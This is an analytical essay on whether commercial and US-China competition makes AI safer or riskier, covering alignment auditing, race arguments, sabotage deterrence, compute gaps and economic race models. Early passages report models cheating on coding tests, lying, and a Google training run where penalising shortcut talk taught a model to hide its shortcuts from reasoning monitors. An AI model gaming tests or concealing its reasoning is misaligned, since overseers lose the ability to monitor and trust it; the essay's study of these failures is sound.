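Will Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that pressure to release new models gave companies strong reasons to build better tools for finding faults in them. His example is Petri, an AI auditor that holds long, realistic conversations with another model and tries to draw out deception, sabotage, sycophancy and other bad behaviour. A separate model then scores the conversation. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said Petri gave researchers their first alignment score that they could work to improve. Misalignment scores fell sharply in 2025, even as models became more capable. Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with significant progress, but not Elon Musk's company xAI.

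xAI is an important exception because it was competing in the same market. Competition may have rewarded companies that were already trying to measure alignment but not led others to start. The improvement also followed a bad period. Leike's post *Alignment is not solved* recalls that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on the tests that check whether a program works, and that OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Programmers paying for these models had good reason to complain, so competition is most likely to fix this kind of fault.

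Leike thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable, but he says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that people still have to do the work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in the same article, thinks the amount of risk depends heavily on how hard people try. He has written that the existential risk from misalignment could come down to 7%, given political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety. Competition might lead to some of that investment, but it is unlikely to produce the coordination.

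*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), whose graphs illustrate its writer's intuitions rather than measurements, agrees that more capable models have also been better aligned. However, it judges the improvement too small for the higher stakes their new abilities create. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* expresses more concern about what training rewards, and describes current models as pursuing something like apparent success at a task rather than doing the task well. It does not allege deliberate sabotage, but it argues that the problem would eventually be existentially catastrophic if left unsolved. Market pressure may not help much, because customers can often see only apparent success.

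An accidental experiment at Google shows how much a model's behaviour can differ from how it appears. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for signs of trouble. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) highlights a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common, which would have made the model seem to be becoming much more honest to anyone who judged it by those words.

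Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the training process did not have access to the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty had taught it to stop mentioning them.

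Competition did not cause this mistake, and Google published the result, which a company worried only about appearances might not have done. But a company under pressure to show better safety scores could make the same mistake without running the comparison. Its model would then look safer to customers, regulators and its own managers but be harder to monitor.

Rinehart's deeper argument comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that people learn what is safe largely by trying things and correcting their mistakes. Each correction adds knowledge that makes the next one easier, so stopping because the next step might be dangerous also means giving up the knowledge needed to deal with the danger. Aviation developed much like this, but investigators could study each crash because most of the world was unharmed by it. Trial and error can prepare developers for an existential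 failure only if smaller failures come first and resemble it closely enough to learn from. Rinehart accepts that the progress of 2025 may not continue in much more capable models. Google's training run is the sort of mistake Wildavsky hoped people would learn from, because it was small, harmed nobody, and could be compared with a second run.

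## The argument over a race between states, 2018 to 2026

Customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to be careful, but no higher authority can penalize the United States or China. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among around five companies and one between the two superpowers. Anyone who wants American labs to slow down has to answer the objection that China would then overtake them.

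### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence would be like having billions of tireless scientists, who could do decades of military research in a few years. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed much of Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, compared with more than 3,000 for Iraq.

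Nuclear weapons normally protect a weaker country, because it can still destroy its attacker's cities. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would remove that protection by finding hidden submarines, sending swarms of tiny drones to disable missile launchers and building thousands of interceptors. Nick Bostrom called a lead large enough for "complete world domination" a decisive strategic advantage. If no country could gain such an advantage, coming second would be unpleasant but survivable, and the forum post *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats the possibility of gaining one as a separate claim that needs its own defence.

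Aschenbrenner thinks the worst outcome is a dictatorship winning the race. Like Amodei, he thinks a dictator with AI would no longer depend on people's obedience, so the regime might never fall. If it also ruled the rest of the world, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

He also argues that a lead makes AI safer. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical point, or move much of its computing power to alignment research, and still be well ahead, while a country two months ahead could do neither. The 2013 race model partly supports this, since a leader that knows it is far ahead can take more precautions. But a lead helps only if the leader uses it for safety, and in Stafford and colleagues' model the leader may instead hurry to finish before its rival causes a disaster.

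Aschenbrenner considers a treaty between equals "fanciful". When the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither would have gained much by cheating and building some more. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, where the first country to cheat could gain a decisive advantage. He therefore wants the United States to get so far ahead that China gives up hope of winning, and only then offer a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of its benefits and a promise of non-interference.

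The plan is most dangerous just before the deal. A Chinese government that could see it was losing would have little time left to respond, and Aschenbrenner admits that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous".

### Whether talk of a race creates one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an AI race from the risks of telling people that they are in one. They worried that both might encourage developers to neglect safety or make conflict more likely. They accepted that talk of a race had some basis. In 2017 China had announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and research groups were competing for a small pool of talented people.

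In a trust dilemma, talk alone could start a race. If one government is wrongly convinced that its rival has already sped up, it will accelerate too, and the rival will respond by speeding up, which makes the false belief true.

American governments have made this mistake before. In the late 1950s, the United States rushed to close a missile gap that did not exist. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) quotes Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND, recalling that key experts believed they "were again in a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent". "Again" presumably refers to the race with Germany, which turned out not to be close to building a bomb.

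Companies can benefit from the idea of a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how, in 2017, Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would hand China the lead. OpenAI's AI policy suggestions to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times. Profit and national rivalry reinforce each other here, because a company can use fear of a foreign rival to avoid rules that would slow it down. The race models leave this out because they don't include lobbying.

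In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that China is not racing to AGI and that the only race is between American companies. They found no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on getting factories, hospitals and other businesses to use AI, and according to Transformer it never mentions AGI. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state-led attempt to build AGI would probably require.

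The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do say they want to build AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper, the Wire China article and the research behind Transformer's account, so these are not three independent judgements. Public plans also show only what a government wants now and is willing to publish, whereas Aschenbrenner argues that China will mobilise once AGI looks near.

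If he is right about that, an American race might prompt China to race too. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes this accusation, saying that Aschenbrenner's essays help create the dangerous world they claim to describe. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who thought governments had failed to remove earlier existential threats because they put defending the nation ahead of defending humanity.

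It is hard to test whether the rhetoric has had this effect, because nobody can observe the same decade without it, but there is some anecdotal evidence. In 2025 the American government published its AI Action Plan during a conference in Shanghai, and in the first line it declared a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

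### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main premises of the case for racing but argue that they count against it. They assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. For the advantage to be decisive, AI would have to improve in a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. The technology would also have to overcome a nuclear deterrent.

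If an American superintelligence would leave China defenceless, China has a strong reason to stop the United States from building one. It might use cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories. That would risk American retaliation, but Chinese leaders might prefer that risk to permanent subjection.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States could race without running much risk of war, and reject all three. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The United States might keep its work secret, but even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and a huge data centre is much harder to hide than a document. Or China might hold off from attacking because it thought it could still win, but then the race would be very close, and the United States would not have the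 lead that was supposed to give it time for safety work. Better security also gives a rival more reason to attack the technology, since the rival cannot steal it.

The same premises make losing control more dangerous. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could presumably defeat those of the country that built it. And because it would have arrived through very rapid progress, methods that controlled last month's system might fail on this month's, with little time to invent new ones. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects the sudden leap should think loss of control more likely than someone who expects slow progress does, but they take no position on how likely it is.

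Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners would threaten the democracy it was meant to protect. The handful of executives or officials who controlled it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over China, which would make a coup much easier. Robinson, who considers the United States more dangerous abroad than China, would add that other countries have no reason to welcome an American victory.

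Katzke and Futerman use an example to show why a government might race anyway. In it, the United States could build superintelligence now, with a 10% chance of losing control of it and killing everyone. If the US government holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will go ahead, and it considers being at China's mercy as bad as extinction. A government that cares only about its own survival will build the system.

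The example leaves out the risk of war. If building also carried an independent 15% chance of a ruinous war, the total chance of disaster would rise to 23.5%, and holding back would be the better choice. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to below 10% would also make holding back the better choice, even without the risk of war.

### What a defender of racing would deny

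If superintelligence would not give one country a decisive advantage, there is much less danger of war, but also little reason to hurry. If AI spreads gradually, as electricity did, a country can come second and still defend itself. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes conflicting views on whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance.

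A better reply is that China may notice too late. Katzke and Futerman say there is no race against a government that is unaware of superintelligence, but Aschenbrenner expects the Chinese government to become aware of it and then catch up quickly. The United States could therefore gain by starting early. But American advocates publish their plans. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei openly called for "robust military superiority" over authoritarian countries.

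The defender could also deny that China would attack. American nuclear weapons deter attacks on data centres as well as cities, and governments have held back from preventive attacks in easier circumstances. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, though China had no nuclear weapons with which to respond until 1964. The assumption that China would attack is probably the weakest premise of the Manhattan Trap, although a Chinese bomb threatened the United States much less than an American superintelligence would threaten China.

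Aschenbrenner accepts that racing would risk an attack and a loss of control, but he still thinks it is the best choice because any treaty would fail. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether governments could trust a treaty.

Katzke and Futerman think they could, and illustrate a trust dilemma with these payoffs for each state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
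| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

(Their printed table has the 0 and the 2 the other way round, on the usual reading, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did. Their explanation requires this version.)

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than 11% sure that its rival will too. This is why Katzke and Futerman say inspections could be far from perfect. But the result depends on scoring being left behind at 0, only slightly worse than a race. If the score were −71, a state would have to be 90% sure. People who favour racing generally think being left behind would be far worse than a race, so they will demand much better inspections.

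Katzke and Futerman also draw on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to catch a cheat often exposes military secrets. Arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell the banned technology from civilian equipment and when the economy does not yet depend on it. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions because it would need the largest data centres. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Another problem is that the companies closest to superintelligence use similar data centres for their commercial products.

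### When cooperation holds in RAND's model

Abraham and colleagues' model, published by RAND, shows how much detection matters. In the two-country game described earlier, *A* is the payoff for getting AGI first, *B* is the payoff for coming second, *x* is the slower country's chance of winning, and *c* is the amount both lose if either accelerates. The table uses invented values: *A* = 120, *B* = 20, *x* = 0.2 and *c* = 10.

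| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 70, 70 | 30, 90 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 90, 30 | 60, 60 |

Accelerating is better for each country whatever the other does, so both accelerate and end up with 60 instead of 70. If *c* were above 30, neither would gain by accelerating first.

Both governments need to see the danger the same way. If one put *c* at 40 and the other at 10, the less worried government would accelerate, and the more worried one, expecting this, would accelerate too.

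In a longer version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose they agree to keep to the baseline pace, and that if either cheats, both will accelerate for good. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. If the products that countries develop along the way earn the same at either pace, Abraham and colleagues' condition for keeping the agreement simplifies to:

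*c* > *q*(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

Here *q* is the chance that AGI arrives in any given round. With the values in the table, the agreement holds as long as *q* is below one in three, even though the countries would certainly accelerate if they played only once. A country that cheats gets a head start only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but both countries are certain to face the extra danger eventually, because neither will ever slow down again.

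A round can represent the time it takes to detect cheating. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within a year and detection takes a year, *q* is 50% and the agreement fails. If inspectors need only three months, *q* is about 16% and the agreement holds. If cheating can't be detected and punished, states would cooperate only if they earned more before AGI arrives by developing at the baseline pace than by accelerating, which seems unlikely if faster development produces better products.

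The model keeps *q* the same in every round. In reality, *q* would probably rise as AGI came closer, and the agreement in this example would collapse once *q* passed one in three. A government that expected the collapse would have less reason to comply before then. This is close to Aschenbrenner's worry about treaties, and faster inspections would only partly address it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

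*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals can restrain one another without trust. Dan Hendrycks wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Two months before it appeared, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI war". The paper recommends that the United States compete in chips, weapons and economic strength, but it warns against racing for sole control of superintelligence.

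Such a dash would threaten every other country, because the developer would either lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to sabotage the project, first by secretly spoiling its training runs and, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres. Since every government knows this, none should try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war, and think it already describes the position of the superpowers. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of what happens inside.

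Governments do sabotage each other's weapons programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied raids on Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. But Germany, Iran and North Korea did not abandon their programmes for fear of sabotage, and North Korea now has nuclear weapons. These cases are better evidence that countries will attack than that the threat of attack will stop a project.

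It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but AI improves step by step, and a training run for a new commercial model may look much like a bid for dominance. A government could start a war over a commercial model, or wait until it was too late to stop a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves count setting thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the open-ended problems that have no purely technical solution.

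Better security could make deterrence more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if data centres become very resistant to hacking and other secret sabotage, missiles will be the only way left to stop a rival's project. A government would then have to choose between tolerating the project and risking war.

A country could also spread its work across several places. If each act of sabotage had an independent 80% chance of success, a single project would survive 20% of the time, but at least one of four would survive 59% of the time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that stability requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and to sabotage it, and hidden copies would weaken both.

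Still, MAIM has an advantage over racing because each side gains by slowing the other, and as *Against racing to AGI* points out, both end up going more slowly. Katzke and Futerman suggest that fear of such a conflict might be enough to enforce a treaty. They predict much the same reaction from rivals to a bid for superintelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues do. That reaction could prevent a race or start a war, depending on how clearly governments have agreed beforehand what is forbidden.

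### How close the race is

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which estimates the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite photographs to work out how much power the buildings could use, then used sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the working chips were equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a common yardstick for computing power, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or about 12% at the top of the range.

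Cottier and Bye searched for other large Chinese sites and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

The two countries' largest sites are only part of what they have, but chip production shows a similar gap. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia and thought it unlikely to catch up by 2030. Huawei is particularly short of fast memory. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

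In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected electricity, rather than chips, to limit the largest data centres. He noted that in a decade China had built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States had in total. Electricity is still China's main advantage, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026). So far this advantage has not made up for China's shortage of chips.

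Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article citing South China Morning Post figures, puts the rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million H100s is about 12 times Horinger's capacity and nearly that of Colossus 2. But foreign governments could cut off access in a crisis, so rented computing power is less useful for a secret state project than for ordinary business.

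The gap between AI models is much narrower than the gap in computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind their competitors. A nine-month lead would fall between the two years Aschenbrenner considers healthy and the two months he thinks would leave no margin for safety. The six-month pause he has in mind would use up two-thirds of that lead.

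A wider gap weakens his case for hurrying but strengthens his case for using the lead. If American labs could stop for a year without losing first place, fear of China would be a poor reason to keep going. A lead that large would also support critics who say the companies have exaggerated the race. If the gap is narrow, the fear is more reasonable, but winning is less likely to make anyone safe because the winner would have no time to spare for alignment research.

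Katzke and Futerman's argument holds whether the race is close or one state is far ahead. A close race leaves no time for safety, and a state that is hopelessly behind has more reason to attack or steal from the leader. Theft could also suddenly narrow a wide gap. Aschenbrenner thought American labs' security was so poor that China could copy their algorithms, or even a finished model, without matching their spending on chips.

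In RAND's model, a wide gap between the two countries should make cooperation easier. The published version gives them equal chances of winning, but suppose instead that the leader has a 95% chance if both keep to the baseline pace. Accelerating alone could raise the leader's chance to 98%, or the follower's from 5% to 10%. With *A* − *B* at 100 and *c* at 10, the leader would gain 3 and the follower 5, each at a cost of 10. Neither would accelerate if it trusted the other to hold back, whereas two equal rivals with the same *A* − *B* and *c* would both accelerate in a one-off game.

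The threat of sabotage restrains mainly the leader, because the leader has the largest and most visible data centres and the follower has the stronger motive to attack them. If the follower falls so far behind that it can no longer get past the leader's defences, the threat stops working just when the leader is closest to dominance.

Governments can also change the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Such a sale would narrow the gap between China and the United States, and Nvidia, an American company, would profit from it.

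## How the number of competing firms affects risk, 2025 to 2026

Governments influence how many companies compete when they block a merger, break up a monopoly or subsidise a newcomer. Competition law generally treats more competitors as an improvement, but in the 2013 race model extra teams usually made a disaster more likely. Three economic models from 2025 and 2026 give different answers about how the number of firms affects risk. In one of the two that the economist Mattias Polborn worked on, two rivals are more dangerous than five, and in the other, splitting an industry among more firms always adds risk.

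### A limit that nobody can see

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) begins with the Manhattan Project. In 1942 some of the project's physicists worried that an atomic explosion might set off nuclear fusion in the air or the sea and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking that slavery under the Nazis would be better than taking that chance. According to Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, which contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb. Compton later said he would stop the American project if the chance of disaster was above about three in a million. Calculations put the chance slightly lower, and the work continued.

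Polborn calls that degree of precision "pure fantasy". A bomb either could ignite the atmosphere or could not, so the question was how likely the physicists were to have the wrong theory. Bomb designers did sometimes get the physics wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its designers had thought one form of lithium in the fuel was almost inert.

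In the model, each player decides how powerful to make its technology. Above some level of power, the technology destroys everyone. Nobody knows that level, but it is the same for all players, so the risk depends only on the most powerful version that anyone builds. If everyone survives, the players compete for a prize, and a number *α* sets how strongly extra power improves a player's chance of winning. A player with twice its rival's power is twice as likely as the rival to win when *α* is 1, and eight times as likely when *α* is 3.

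A catastrophe is worth −1 to every player, surviving without the prize is worth 0, and winning is worth *v*. If *v* is 0.1, a player would be equally happy with surviving without the prize or taking a gamble with a 9% chance of extinction and a 91% chance of the prize. Few people would accept that gamble, so a player with even that value of *v* is fairly reckless.

A player less powerful than the strongest rival can catch up without adding risk, because the strongest player's power already sets the risk. All the players therefore end up at the same level of power, even if some care much more about survival than others. The player who values the prize most is the most tempted to go further, so that player's preferences determine the level for everyone. Suppose *α* is 3 and risk rises in proportion to power. Two players who each value the prize at 0.01 can settle at a risk of 0.7%. If a player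 who values it at 0.5 replaces one of them, the risk is at least 23%, however cautious the other is.

Everyone choosing maximum power is always a Nash equilibrium, because one player's restraint achieves nothing if the others show none. Polborn concentrates on the safest equilibrium instead, following an older argument that players would naturally settle on it. For that equilibrium to hold, the most eager of the *N* players must not gain from a slight increase in power:

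*α* × (*N* − 1)/*N*² × *v*/(1 + *v*/*N*) ≤ *ε*

The left side measures a player's incentive to add power. Adding 1% to a player's power raises its chance of winning by *α*(*N* − 1)/*N*² percentage points, and *v* is the value of winning. Dividing by 1 + *v*/*N* accounts for the share of the prize that a player expects and would lose in a catastrophe. On the right, *ε* is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when power rises by 1%.

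The table gives the left side for a prize worth 0.1, and the risk at which the two sides are equal if risk rises in proportion to power.

| Players | Left side | Risk when *α* is 3 | Risk when *α* is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0238*α* | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.0215*α* | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 0.0157*α* | 4.5% | 32% |

The temptation to take risks falls as players join because a little extra power is less likely to beat four rivals than one. The harm a player does itself hardly changes, since a player killed in a catastrophe loses just as much however many others die. In an ordinary pollution problem, by contrast, each polluter suffers a smaller share of the damage as the number of polluters grows. A single player would have no rival to beat and would take no risk, so the risk is greatest with two. If a small advantage in power nearly guarantees victory, players will abandon all restraint even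 for a trivial prize.

The condition covers only small increases in power, so it overstates how much extra rivals reduce risk. With five players and *α* at 30, a player at the 32% risk level would gain by adding 6% to its power, because its chance of winning would rise from 20% to 59% while the risk rose by only about two percentage points. The risk must reach about 38% before no player can gain from an increase of any size. That threshold is 40% for three players and 42% for two, so extra rivals reduce the risk only slightly in this example.

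The result also assumes that all the players share one limit, so five equally powerful systems are no more dangerous than one. That assumption fits the fear of igniting the atmosphere, which depended on a single fact of physics, but AI systems might fail separately. If five labs each ran an independent 4.5% risk, the combined risk would be 21%, compared with 13% for two labs each running an independent 6.7% risk.

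### A fixed pool of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (May 2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first but leaves less for safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause what the economists call "doom".

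A simple race with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An industry has 100 units of resources and spends half on speed. A firm's chance of finishing first equals its share of that spending, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. With two firms, each spends 25 units on speed, and a firm that moves one unit from safety to speed raises its chance of winning by 1 percentage point. With five firms, each spends 10 units on speed, and the same move raises a firm's chance by 1.6 points.

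The firm in the five-way race takes that unit from a smaller safety budget, so its safety suffers more. But its safety matters only if it wins, which happens a fifth of the time, compared with half the time in a two-way race. If risk depends on the percentage by which a firm cuts its safety budget, these two effects cancel out, and the firm shifts resources towards speed because doing so raises its chance of winning by more.

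More firms therefore mean more risk, and above a critical market size firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose a firm gains 100 if it wins safely and loses 1,000 in a disaster, whoever causes it. If the chance of disaster is 5%, the expected value of reaching AGI first is 45. That value turns negative once the chance passes about 9%, and at 15% it is −65, so the firm would rather nobody built AGI. But if a rival builds it at the same 15% risk, the firm's expected value is −150, so the firm is still better off by 85 if it builds AGI first.

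In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, Wioletta Dziuda says that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The economists think this helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation while investing billions in it. A rule that binds every firm would relieve each of the pressure to keep up. Executives may also want regulation because it would benefit their own firms. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mentions critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

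Giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because developers can put more into both speed and safety, but above the critical size it makes AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. A government would first need to know whether its industry was above or below the critical size, and could do harm by guessing wrong.

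A public project that put safety ahead of speed could also help, by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private rivals to be more careful. A believable promise from one company to go slowly could help too, since in this model its competitors should respond by slowing down.

### The hurdle for slowing down

Gan's model, published in November 2026, separates two reasons why competing labs go faster than they would under a common rule. The labs are racing for a commercial prize, and each ignores the danger its speed creates for the others (the hazard externality). Both add to the harm from rivalry, but they require different remedies.

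Each lab chooses what share of its computing power goes to capability research, which makes its models more powerful. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. Halving the capability share from 50% to 25% delays AI that surpasses human scientists by only four months, from 18 months to 22, because computing power doubles every six months and a slower lab therefore has more of it for its later work.

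Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce danger before a lab will accept it. The answer depends on *V*, the amount by which total hazard would fall if every lab took a month longer. Total hazard is the monthly hazard summed over the whole period, so a *V* of 1% means that the delay lowers it by 0.01. For example, one of three otherwise level labs might arrive a month before the others.

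- Its chance of the prize rises from 33.3% to about 35%, or by 5% of what it was. The prize makes up half of everything the labs have at stake, so the lab's expected payoff rises by 2.5%.
- It also receives that payoff a month sooner, which is worth another 0.25%.
- Its systems create a third of the industry's hazard, so its extra speed adds a third of *V* to the total.

The lab therefore gains 2.75% by speeding up, and it accepts a month of delay only if *V*/3 is at least that large. *V* must then be at least 8.25% a month, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

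For any number of labs *N*, let *r* be the monthly discount rate, *π* the prize's share of the total stake, and *κ* the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates. A month's head start raises a lab's expected payoff by *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* through the prize and by *r* through earlier arrival. Setting the sum equal to *V*/*N* and multiplying by *N* gives the racing hurdle:

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

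With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at 0.5, discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality 0.5 and the contest 7.5. Under a common rule, all the labs arrive together, so no lab can win the prize by being faster, and the group counts the whole of *V*. The group accepts a month's delay whenever *V* is at least 0.25%, a hurdle 33 times lower than without the rule. This lower hurdle lengthens the 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

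The contest's share is large partly because of how Gan chose the numbers. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set *κ* to produce that result. Discounting and the hazard externality could account for a hurdle of only 0.75%, so the contest had to account for the rest. The calculation shows how strong the contest must be if labs race that hard, but it doesn't measure the contest in today's industry.

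Changing the number of labs while keeping the value of the prize and of each company the same gives these results:

| Racing labs | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

When four labs compete, they spend 95% of their resources on capability research, the most they can, and the other 5% on safety. Adding a fifth lab changes nothing because the others cannot go any faster. A lone lab would have no rivals to beat and no other lab's losses to ignore, so its hurdle would be 0.25%, the same as under the common rule.

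### Why an extra rival has opposite effects

In that calculation, Gan divides a fixed amount of hazard among the labs, so each lab's systems become less dangerous as others join. This isolates the change in incentives, but a new lab with its own data centres presumably adds some danger. Gan also runs a version in which each lab adds the same hazard regardless of how many labs there are. The hurdle is then 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Individual labs race hardest when there are three of them and slightly less hard when there are more. The industry's total risk still rises with every lab from one to five, because there are more sources of danger.

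Similarly, in Polborn's 2025 model, individual players show more restraint once there are enough rivals. But his players share one unknown limit, so a newcomer who is no more reckless than the others adds nothing to the total risk, and only the improvement in restraint affects it.

The models also treat a firm's own carelessness differently. When *α* is 1, a 1% increase in power raises a firm's chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points with two firms and by 0.16 with five. In the 2025 model, the extra danger to the firm is the same with two firms as with five, so the temptation to be careless falls as the number of firms grows. If a firm's carelessness could cause a disaster only when that firm won, the chance that it mattered would fall from a half to a fifth. The danger would then fall more steeply than the gain in the chance of winning, so the temptation would rise.

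AI has features of each model. The leading labs use similar methods and quickly copy one another, so they may well be approaching the same unknown limit. A model could also escape because one company guarded its computers badly, and this becomes more likely as the number of companies grows. A start-up that hires researchers from its rivals and outbids them for scarce chips mostly divides the industry's existing resources, while one that brings in new investors may add to them.

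Merging every lab into one would reduce the danger in all three models. Merging five labs into two would increase it in the 2025 model, where two is the worst number, but reduce it in the other two models. The same difference applies to countries, because a race between the United States and China has two competitors. None of the models includes the danger that a lone developer would abuse its power.

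### Two causes that multiply

The hazard externality and the contest reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard is willing to accept three times as much danger for any given gain, including the gain from winning the prize. The table shows Gan's hurdle and the chance of catastrophe for each combination when there are three labs.

| | Speed helps win the prize | Speed does not affect the prize |
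|---|---|---|
| **Labs count a third of the hazard they add** | 8.25%, 75% risk | 0.75%, 12% risk |
| **Labs count all the hazard they add** | 2.75%, 33% risk | 0.25%, 6% risk |

The share of the risk attributed to the contest depends on which cause a government imagines removing first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. If the labs already count all the hazard they add, removing the contest cuts the risk from 33% to 6%, which is only 39% of that reduction. Neither figure is more correct, and their average is 65%. Quoting the 91% alone as the share of AI risk that comes from competing for money would be a mistake.

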